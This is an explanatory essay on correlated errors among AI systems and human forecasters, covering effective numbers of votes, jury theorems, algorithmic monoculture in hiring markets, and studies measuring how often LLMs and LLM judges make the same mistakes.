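Ten systems with ρ = 0.4 are worth 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 1/ρ, or 2.5. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine LLMs that graded the same items. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes.

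Human experts also make correlated errors. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) averaged the forecasts of randomly chosen groups of professional forecasters, using US survey data from 1968 to 2023. As the groups grew, the squared error of the average levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60% for inflation, with most of the gain coming from the first five to ten forecasters. If those levels are read as ρ, even an unlimited panel of economists is equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Economists do not run on a common base model, so a high ρ does not prove that AI systems share one.

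### How much better a shared foundation has to be

A common base model may be worth its correlation if it makes every system in the group more accurate. To find the break-even point, compare n systems on a common foundation, each with error variance σ² and correlation ρ, with n independent systems that each have a larger error variance, τ². The independent group's average has a variance of τ²/n. The group on the common foundation wins only if

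τ²/σ² > 1 + (n − 1)ρ

For ten systems with ρ = 0.4, the right-hand side is 4.6, so sharing helps only if each independent system has more than 4.6 times the error variance, or a typical error more than 2.1 times as large. That is a large improvement to expect from a common base model. If the products built on it typically miss by two days, ten independent products would still give a better average as long as they typically missed by less than 4.3 days. An importer choosing a single product would still take the two-day product, but the association should prefer the average of the ten independent ones.

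At the same correlation, the requirement grows with the size of the group, from 1.4 for two systems to about 41 for a hundred. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* similarly concludes that when a group mixes several types of forecaster, the most accurate type should be in the majority if the group is small, while the type whose members' errors vary together least should dominate if it is large.

The rule is strict because it compares the common foundation with fully independent systems, which a buyer of AI products may be unable to find. If the alternative systems' errors are also correlated, the requirement becomes the ratio of the two groups' values of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Against ten alternatives with a correlation of 0.2, it falls from 4.6 to 1.6. Kohli's panel suggests that it can fall much further, because two pairs of judges from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different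 companies averaged 0.39. With ten systems at those values, the common foundation would give the better pooled answer if the alternatives had 9% more error variance. Two pairs are weak evidence, and right-or-wrong grades are only a rough guide to errors measured in days. Still, an analyst should measure the alternatives' correlation before paying for diversity.

### What correlation does to a vote

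Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, so groups vote on them. The classical result on voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability p greater than one half, and their errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the number of voters increases through the odd numbers, and it approaches certainty. With p = 0.7, three voters are right 78% of the time and nine are right 90% of the time.

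Voters who are kept apart can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise, because shared evidence and shared ways of thinking correlate votes even when no voter influences another.

The accuracy of a majority vote depends heavily on the pattern of shared errors, as a small invented example shows. Three systems answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets six right. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 65% of such questions. If instead exactly two systems are wrong on each of six questions, with each of the three possible pairs failing together twice, the majority is right on only four questions, fewer than any single system. If all three systems are wrong on the same two questions, and each is also wrong alone on two others, the majority is right on eight.

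In both arrangements, every system is right 60% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.17. The results differ because a majority vote of three fails when two systems are wrong, and a third error on the same question doesn't change the outcome. Neither pairwise correlation nor the effective number of votes therefore determines how accurate a vote will be. An analyst has to count how often a majority of the systems is wrong on the same question.

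A formula for votes needs some assumption about the pattern. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, assume that every pair has the same correlation, c, and that there is no further dependence among three or more voters. For three voters, their formula simplifies to

probability that the majority is right = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3c)

so the vote beats a single voter only if c is below one third, whatever the value of p. The simplification is a calculation from their general equation. The assumption limits its use, since it cannot accommodate a correlation above 0.25 among nine voters, and Kohli's nine judges had 0.39.

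A model of shared evidence is a more natural fit for products that retrieve the same document. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) let jurors differ only in how they interpret one body of evidence. That evidence can be misleading, such as a hair that the wind blew onto a crime scene. As the jury grows, its majority approaches the best possible interpretation of the evidence. The probability of a correct verdict approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

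Suppose the port bulletin points to the wrong answer on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and each product independently interprets it correctly 80% of the time. One product is right 74% of the time and a majority vote of three is right 82% of the time, but a vote of a million would still be wrong on one question in ten, because adding products corrects only misreadings of the bulletin, not errors in the bulletin itself.

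### When the best single system beats the group

The claim that a group beats its average member is much weaker than the claim that it beats its best one. A single system beats the average of n others if its error variance is less than that of each other system divided by the group's effective number of votes. Against ten independent systems, it would need less than a tenth of their individual error variance. Against ten with ρ = 0.4, it needs less than 46%, or a typical error about a third smaller. Correlation therefore makes it easier for the best single system to beat the group, because averaging reduces the group's error by less.

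According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding less competent voters can also make a majority less reliable, even if everyone's errors are independent. But when errors are independent, a weaker member at least gives the group a chance to outvote a stronger member's mistake.

Kohli compared the vote of a panel of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the panel's best judge. Three of the tests concerned the logic of short texts, and the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The panel scored 72.0% to the best judge's 71.8% on the first test, but the best judge did better on the other two, by 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. On the first test, removing any one of six of the judges would have raised the panel's score. These results are compatible with earlier work that found panels of LLMs do better than single judges,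 because that work compared panels with the average judge.

Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, raising the first score to 72.2%. The more reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges with the same error rates would have achieved.

Kohli's comparison favours the single judge in one respect, because finding the best judge required the right answers. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on the first test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the second. A buyer with a few hundred checked answers from its own work can probably pick a good single system. Without such answers, a buyer may reasonably prefer the vote, which protects against choosing the worst system even when the vote is less accurate than the best one.

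### Where the formulas stop working

The formulas for averages assume that all pairs have the same correlation, but they also work for unequal pairs if the average variance and average covariance are used, because the variance of a plain average depends only on those two averages. Diebold and colleagues found a near-perfect fit to their forecasters for essentially this reason. Kohli also checked the assumption using the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, a number that grows when many errors move together. This gave 2.16 effective votes instead of 2.18.

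Unequal correlations matter more when changing the weights or the products in the pool. Suppose eight of ten equally accurate products share a base and have pairwise error correlations of 0.8, while the other two are independent. A plain average of the ten is worth 1.8 independent votes. Giving each independent product nearly as much weight as the whole block of eight would raise this to 3.2. The ceiling of 1/ρ is also unreliable here, because an eleventh product would add almost nothing if it came from the common base but a good deal if it were independent.

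A shared bias is more dangerous because the formulas assume that each system's errors average out to zero over many questions, and the usual correlation calculation subtracts each system's average error first. Ten products that are always eight days too low could therefore have a measured correlation of zero and ten effective votes, yet their average would still be eight days too low. The association can estimate an old, steady bias from past forecasts and subtract it, but it could not do this for a new bias, such as the one in the month when the ships first went around Africa.

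Even a small shared bias changes the break-even rule, because its square adds to the squared error of the average however many systems there are. The ten products with a typical error of two days and a correlation of 0.4 could beat ten independent products only if the independent ones had more than 4.6 times the error variance. If the common base also makes all ten products two days too low, that threshold rises to 14.6 times, and independent products without the bias would give the better average even if they typically missed by a week.

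## Judging competing decision-makers that use the same algorithm

Competing firms each act on their own answer, whereas an average or a vote combines several answers into one decision. Once one firm hires a worker, the others can't. Two firms that use the same ranking want the same person, so the firm that hires second has to take the next person on that ranking, which has the same errors for both firms.

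### Two firms and one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own ranking, but it gives both firms the same list, while their own rankings err independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available on its list. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, so the total value of the people they hire measures how well the firms do together.

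Suppose two of the importers each need a logistics manager and three people apply. Ana would be far better than Ben or Carla, who are equally good. An importer's own ranking puts Ana first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. The shared algorithm puts her first 90% of the time, second 5% and third 5%, so an importer with no rival would choose the algorithm.

If both importers use their own rankings, the one that hires first gets Ana 80% of the time. When it misses her, the other hires her 85% of the time, which is how often it ranks her first or just behind the person already hired. Together, they hire her 97% of the time. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list and miss Ana whenever she is last, so they hire her only 95% of the time.

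| Importer's ranking | Rival's ranking | Importer's chance of hiring Ana | Chance that either hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 48.5% | 97% |
| Shared | Own | 54.25% | 98.5% |
| Own | Shared | 44.25% | 98.5% |
| Shared | Shared | 47.5% | 95% |

An importer improves its own chance of hiring Ana by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both adopting it is therefore an equilibrium, since neither can gain by giving it up alone. Yet each would have had a better chance of hiring her if both had kept their own rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. The importers would do best together if only one of them used the algorithm, but the other would then improve its own chance by adopting it too.

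In this example, the harm occurs only when the algorithm puts Ana first between 85% and 94% of the time. Below 85%, an importer whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own ranking, so they would not both adopt it. Above 94%, their combined results would be better if they shared the algorithm than if both used their own rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some level of accuracy at which a shared algorithm does harm, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. A firm that hires second would then prefer an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of its rival's. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because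 the rival is then more likely to leave the best candidate available.

The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well using it too or relying on its own ranking. By the second condition, a firm relying on its own ranking does better when its rival does the same than when its rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore do worse sharing this algorithm than they would if each relied on its own ranking. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer to adopt it but are still worse off than if neither did.

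The conditions do not always hold. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way of generating noisy rankings, the second firm does no better with an independent ranking than with a copy of the first firm's, so sharing does no harm. With 15 candidates and one common type of noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan even found a case in which the second firm did better with the copy.

The losses they calculate are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' total value is about 4% lower when both use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The harmful range can also be narrow. In the Mallows model, which always meets both conditions, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With three candidates, of whom only the best matters, and private rankings that put that person first 57% of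 the time, sharing is harmful only if the algorithm does so between about 59% and 62% of the time. (That range is a calculation with the model's formulas.)

### Many firms with separate scores

With more firms, separate rankings can have a much larger advantage. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, more candidates than jobs, and noisy scores for candidates. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score for a candidate, while under polyculture each firm sees its own score, with an independent error. Every firm makes offers to candidates who score above the same cutoff, and candidates accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level where accepted offers fill all the jobs.

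Under monoculture, a candidate gets a job if their single score is above the cutoff. Under polyculture, they get a job if the best of their many scores is above it. Using the best score doesn't reward luck if large errors are rare enough, because then everyone's best score contains about the same amount of error. If errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the largest of 100 errors averages 0.49 and is seldom much lower. Ranking candidates by their best score then gives almost the same order as ranking them by true value.

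Peng and Garg prove that under polyculture, as the number of firms grows, the jobs go almost exclusively to the best candidates. This holds for light-tailed noise, such as the normal distribution, in which errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. Under monoculture, extra firms don't change who gets a job, because they add no information. With enough firms, polyculture selects better candidates than monoculture even if each firm's own score is much noisier than the shared one.

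The result reverses if very large overestimates are too common. Peng and Garg (2024) analyse this case, called long-tailed noise, in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*. With such noise, the chance that an error larger than x also exceeds x + d, for any fixed amount d, approaches 1 as x grows. When there are many firms, the cutoff rises so high that only a huge overestimate gets anyone over it. A weak candidate is then almost as likely to clear the cutoff as a strong one, and in the limit jobs go to candidates at random.

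Exponential noise falls between these cases. In a simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 college places, adding colleges hardly changed the chance that a student of any given ability got a place. An analyst comparing separate AI screening products therefore needs to know each product's typical error and how often it gives a weak applicant a score that is far too high.

Candidates may see this differently from firms. In the market model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets it at their favourite firm, because a score above one firm's cutoff is above every firm's. Under polyculture, more candidates settle for a firm they like less. Sending more applications also helps candidates under polyculture, since each one is another chance of a high score. Peng and Garg point out that this favours applicants who can apply widely.

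### How much the firms can lose

The market model does not let firms choose between shared and separate scores. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study how much firms can lose when each chooses for itself. (Robert Kleinberg, who co-wrote this paper, is not the Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the two-firm model.) The *price of anarchy* is the highest total value the firms could achieve with the available rankings, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For the two importers, counting only Ana's value, it is 98.5/95, or about 1.04. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it can never exceed 2, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings.

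The proof compares the people hired in the best arrangement with those hired in equilibrium. In equilibrium, an earlier firm may already have hired someone whom a later firm would hire in the best arrangement. If the people hired early in this way account for at least half the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half the best total. Otherwise, the people still available when their firm's turn comes account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and expect its hires to be worth at least as much as its share of those people. Since no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, the firms together must already be getting at least half the best total.

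The bound assumes that each firm hires one person, every candidate has the same value to all firms, no value is negative, and different rankings err independently. Products adapted from one base model may not meet the last assumption. In the two-firm model, a hire can have negative value, and Kleinberg and Raghavan note that sharing an algorithm can then turn a positive total value into a negative one.

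Each ranking must also be *stochastically consistent*, meaning that for any two candidates, the right order is at least as likely as the wrong one, however the rest are ordered. A ranking with a systematic bias against some people can fail this test. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or about 2.6 at δ = 0.2. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

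A factor of two still allows firms to lose half the possible value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss can come close to half, using an example with two shared rankings and only two valuable candidates. One ranking always puts the better of the two first but orders everyone else at random. The other places both near the top, so firms that all used it would hire both. Each firm prefers the first ranking, so together they nearly always miss the second candidate. The firms share a ranking in both outcomes, so the loss comes from which ranking they choose.

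The bound also compares an equilibrium only with the best use of the available rankings. If all the rankings are poor, the price of anarchy can be close to 1 even though the firms hire badly.

### Pooling the separate scores

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against most objections, although Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model. They accept that several algorithms can bring more information to a market than a single one of similar quality. But they argue that a developer could combine the separate algorithms into one that contains all of that information.

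One simulation modeled a market with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture all firms used the same score, in polyculture each firm had its own, and in pooled monoculture all firms used the average of the separate scores. Firms hired the best candidates under pooled monoculture, slightly weaker ones under polyculture, and the weakest under ordinary monoculture. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once, and for every number of firms tested.

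The pooled algorithm outperforms polyculture because it uses every score in every decision, while polyculture uses only a candidate's highest scores. Averaging 100 independent scores would cut the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.05. Averaging helps less if the scores share errors. At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, no number of scores could bring the standard deviation below 0.32. Shared errors would also make polyculture less accurate, so correlation alone does not reverse the ranking.

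The harder problem is practical, because competing firms would have to share their scores. Hedden and Raghavan also acknowledge that rebuilding many separate evaluations inside one product may not be worthwhile. They expect competition to help, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. The importers' example shows the limit of that argument, since each importer's own ranking contained useful independent information that neither wanted to use.

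### The exclusion debate

Total value does not show who goes without a job. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary algorithmic decisions become a moral problem when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, and so shut the same person out of a broad range of opportunities. They argue that an arbitrary decision by one algorithm is not usually a moral problem in itself.

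*Picking on the Same Person* proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose two firms each reject 40% of applicants. Independent decisions would leave 16% of applicants rejected by both, while a common algorithm would leave 40%, giving a ratio of 2.5. In the paper's experiments, the ratio was generally higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group differences alone could miss people who fail everywhere.

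*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to classify them as recommended or not. The 1,746 positions used 555 models, and the researchers found 42 that served more than one employer. Even where the models differed, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results in later applications for up to 330 days.

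Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, so independent decisions would have left about 3% without one. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than it predicted, for every number of applications. They also had the vendor score a random sample of applicants with 495 models, and each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions like those they had chosen to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

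These figures show that the decisions were correlated, but not that they were mistaken. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, and even firms that screened perfectly would often reject the same weak applicants. Their comparison with an earlier study of 108 large US firms does not rule out this explanation. Rejections in that study were close to independent, but the researchers had sent out invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, so differences in ability could not have made the firms agree.

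Hedden and Raghavan object that monoculture does not leave more people without work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people miss out whether firms use the same algorithm or different ones. After one firm hires a shared algorithm's top choice, the next firm may hire the runner-up, so rejection by one firm does not imply rejection by all. Under polyculture, a person can go jobless even if every algorithm ranks them second. Peng and Garg agree that the number of people left out is the same, but add that monoculture is more likely to exclude those whom fully informed firms would have hired.

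The two sides are partly counting different things. The pymetrics models recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so the number of recommendations was not fixed. Under such a rule, correlated decisions increase the number of people whom no employer seriously considers, even if the number of jobs stays the same. The two sides still disagree about how much being considered matters to someone who does not get the job. Hedden and Raghavan grant that an interview can bring practice and encouragement but think that being screened in is otherwise often worth little. The critics can reply that having to send 25 applications instead of 10 is a real burden, whoever gets the jobs.

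Hedden and Raghavan argue that whether a group is safer with 90 algorithms than with one depends on the biases of the available algorithms. Although 90 algorithms may be unlikely all to be biased against the same group, polyculture can exclude a group even when no algorithm ranks its members last. If each algorithm is extremely biased against some group, using only one is certain to exclude a group, while using several might not. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

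The pymetrics records give that last argument mixed support. Access to one vendor let the researchers examine 156 employers at once. But across the whole vendor, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, which looked acceptable because US guidelines call for scrutiny below 80%. Bommasani and colleagues had to examine each position separately to find that about 11% of positions with enough data fell below 80% by a statistically significant margin.

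### What a shared pool of experience fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of exploration is perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. Suppose the importers can book either of two shipping lines, and the better one happens to deliver its first few containers late. If all the importers use one booking algorithm that learns from everyone's results, it will stop recommending that line, and none of them will find out that it is better. If they use separate algorithms, some will have better luck with the line and keep booking it.

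They tested this idea with a bandit problem, a standard model of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. In each run, 1,000 users chose in turn between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. In monoculture, every user saw all the earlier results. In polyculture, users were split into groups and saw only their own group's results, plus a few initial results shared with everyone. At the end, an observer with all the data picked the option with the better average result. This was the wrong choice more often under monoculture, and the observer made fewer mistakes when there were more groups. A theorem extends the result to any two options with different average rewards, if the users make enough choices.

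Hiring forces some exploration because firms cannot all employ the same person. Even so, in a second simulation, where firms hired afresh from 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, separate algorithms lost less value than a shared one and misjudged fewer candidates at the end. A shared algorithm that started with all the firms' initial information lost the least value and misjudged about as many candidates as the separate algorithms did. The simulation assumed that every firm learned how every other firm's employees performed, which real employers seldom reveal.

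Real platforms can also avoid the problem by experimenting. A search engine sometimes shows a result it rates lower to test whether users like it, and users who ignore recommendations supply further evidence. The danger is greatest when a common algorithm always recommends the option with the best record, its users nearly always comply, and nothing stops them from all choosing the same option.

### When sharing helps and when it hurts

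Whether competing firms gain from dropping a shared algorithm depends on how independent the alternatives are. Suppose the two importers' own rankings come from products built on one base model, which sometimes give identical lists and otherwise err independently. The share of identical lists then equals the error correlation, ρ. The importers' joint chance of hiring Ana falls from 97% at ρ = 0 to 95% at ρ = 0.29, which is no better than with the shared algorithm. At the 0.39 that Kohli measured among LLM judges, it would be about 94%. Competing firms can therefore end up worse off if they replace one accurate algorithm with several less accurate ones built on the same base model, even though independent rankings would help them.

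Results also depend on whether firms follow the common ranking mechanically. If every firm interviews the top candidates, they waste interviews, because only one firm can hire each candidate. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) shows that firms using the same algorithm can do much better collectively if each accounts for its rivals' likely choices. A firm that expects to lose the top candidates might interview people further down the list. This reduces the crowding but adds no information, so firms still overlook good candidates ranked near the bottom.

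Sharing an algorithm is most likely to help competing firms when it is much more accurate than their own methods, when those methods would make similar mistakes anyway, or when it pools information that the firms would otherwise use separately. Sharing is most likely to hurt them when the algorithm is only slightly better than many independent methods that rarely make wild overestimates. The effect on the people being judged also depends on how they are selected. If the number of places is fixed, sharing changes who misses out, but if the pass mark is fixed, it can also increase the number of people who fail at every firm.

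## Measuring how far real models err together

A model's published test score shows how often it is wrong, but not whether other models are wrong on the same questions. An analyst can find out by giving every model the same questions and comparing their mistakes. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which answers count as right and how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

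### From recorded answers to effective votes

The analyst fixes a set of questions and a standard of truth, then marks each model's answer to each question as right or wrong. For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, the error correlation is

ρ = (share of questions both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

The product e₁e₂ is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent. Averaging ρ over all pairs and putting that average into n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] gives the effective number of votes. The last step is to compare the result with a null model, to see how much of the correlation needs explaining.

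Kohli's May 2026 study of nine LLM judges follows this procedure. The judges come from seven model families, and each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item in the first dataset is a pair of short texts, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of the 100 human annotators counts as correct.

On that dataset, each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. Correlations between pairs of judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with the highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those two models' errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 103 items, but a correlation of 0.60 implies about 234. The average correlation of 0.391 yields the panel's 2.18 effective votes, with a range of 2.07 to 2.31 when the items are resampled. That range reflects only chance variation in the items,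 so a different set of judges could fall outside it. Two or three hundred items would have been enough for a stable estimate.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and it was right 90.9% of the time, so someone who treated unanimity as near-certainty would have been misled about one time in eleven.

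Kohli also simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. Their majority was right on about 94% of items, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the real panel's votes closed little of this gap. One standard method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority.

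The count of about two votes barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

A panel can still be useful when it amounts to only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shopping. Their average error correlation was 0.36, making them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

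### What the answer key adds

In some of the shared errors Kohli reports, the human annotators were divided and the judges disagreed with the majority. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which annotators disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the judges' wrong answer.

Mistakes in an answer key can also create correlation. Suppose two unconnected models each get 5% of questions wrong, and the key is wrong on another 3%, where it marks both models wrong. Their measured error correlation is about 0.36. If the models got 30% of questions wrong instead, the same key would produce a correlation of only about 0.07. Key errors therefore distort the measurement more as models improve, and can make good models look more alike than they are.

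*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and audited the answer key, flagging 5.5% of its answers as possibly wrong. Removing those answers changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main source of the errors.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong can choose different wrong options, so their answers give more information than whether each was right or wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. It covered more than 350 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

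On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 open models, where most questions have ten options, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

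The random rate is a weak null model because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one wrong option on each four-option question attracted three quarters of all errors, and the other two split the rest equally, unconnected models would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. The average agreement on HELM is therefore not enough to show that models share anything beyond a tendency to choose the most plausible wrong option. That tendency may itself come from learning from similar data.

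More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, and with a larger increase if the other model was also accurate. Having the same developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. Flawed answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, since two good models will often agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. According to the paper, some wrong answers are also closer to the truth than others, so better models may prefer them.

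Shared errors distort evaluation when one model grades another. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it grades is right on 60. Both are wrong on 15, and on nine of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge marks those nine as correct, along with the 55 that both got right, so the model scores 64% instead of 60%. A model more accurate than the judge tends to lose marks, because the judge rejects its right answers to questions the judge got wrong. On both leaderboards, judges overrated weaker models in this way, especially those from their own developer or family, and underrated stronger ones.

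The same researchers had 20 LLMs rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate hiring. When 20 simulated firms each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With independent rankings, the figure would be 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure unfair exclusion.

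In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, the firms that used LLMs did worst as a group when they all used the same randomly chosen one. They did best when each used a recent model. The recent models' errors were more correlated than those of LLMs picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms used the same LLM, but multiplied it by about seven when firms ranked people at random. This fits Peng and Garg's prediction that separate scores favour people who can apply widely.

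### Models that supervise models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers or label its training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between the two models affects both uses. They tested open models from 2024, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

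The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 87%, CAPA is 0.30, meaning that their agreement exceeds the expected level by 30% of the maximum possible excess. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that divide their probability almost evenly between the same options count as similar even if their top choices differ.

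Nine AI judges graded the written answers of 39 models without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Preventing a judge from grading itself is therefore not enough to remove its bias toward similar models.

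In the training experiments, a small model labelled examples for a larger one. These labels can improve the larger model even when many are wrong, because they contain some information that it lacks. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. It gained more when the two models' errors were less alike, though the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two. Similarity therefore makes a supervisor's labels less useful for training, in addition to making it grade too generously.

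Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, using models to supervise other models will become less reliable just as human supervisors find it harder to spot the mistakes themselves. The experiments show correlations, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

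### Newer models

The newest panel was worth almost the same number of votes as Kohli's. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three datasets in September 2026. The panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, compared with 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 for Kohli's nine judges.

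More than three times as many judges were therefore worth slightly fewer votes. The formula implies an average correlation of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, up from 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33. The larger panel has several models from most of its companies, but that cannot fully account for the rise on the first dataset, because only 42 of the panel's 496 pairs come from the same company. Even if all 42 had a correlation of 1, the remaining pairs would still average 0.44, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's pairs from different companies. This fits the trend that Goel and colleagues found, though two panels are too few to establish a trend.

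Li and colleagues also show that the count depends on the panel's purpose. If the aim is to reproduce the range of human opinion rather than the majority answer, the 32 judges come about as close as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. To account for tempting wrong options, they improved on the random-choice null model by using, for each pair, the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs still averaged 0.09 to 0.17 for shared wrong answers, with the lower values for pairs that wrote less alike. But the null model still assumes that a model's errors are spread evenly over the questions,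 so agreement that arises because some questions are harder counts as above chance.

### Difficulty as an explanation

Models can make correlated errors just because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. If half the questions are hard, their errors have a correlation of 0.19 over the whole test.

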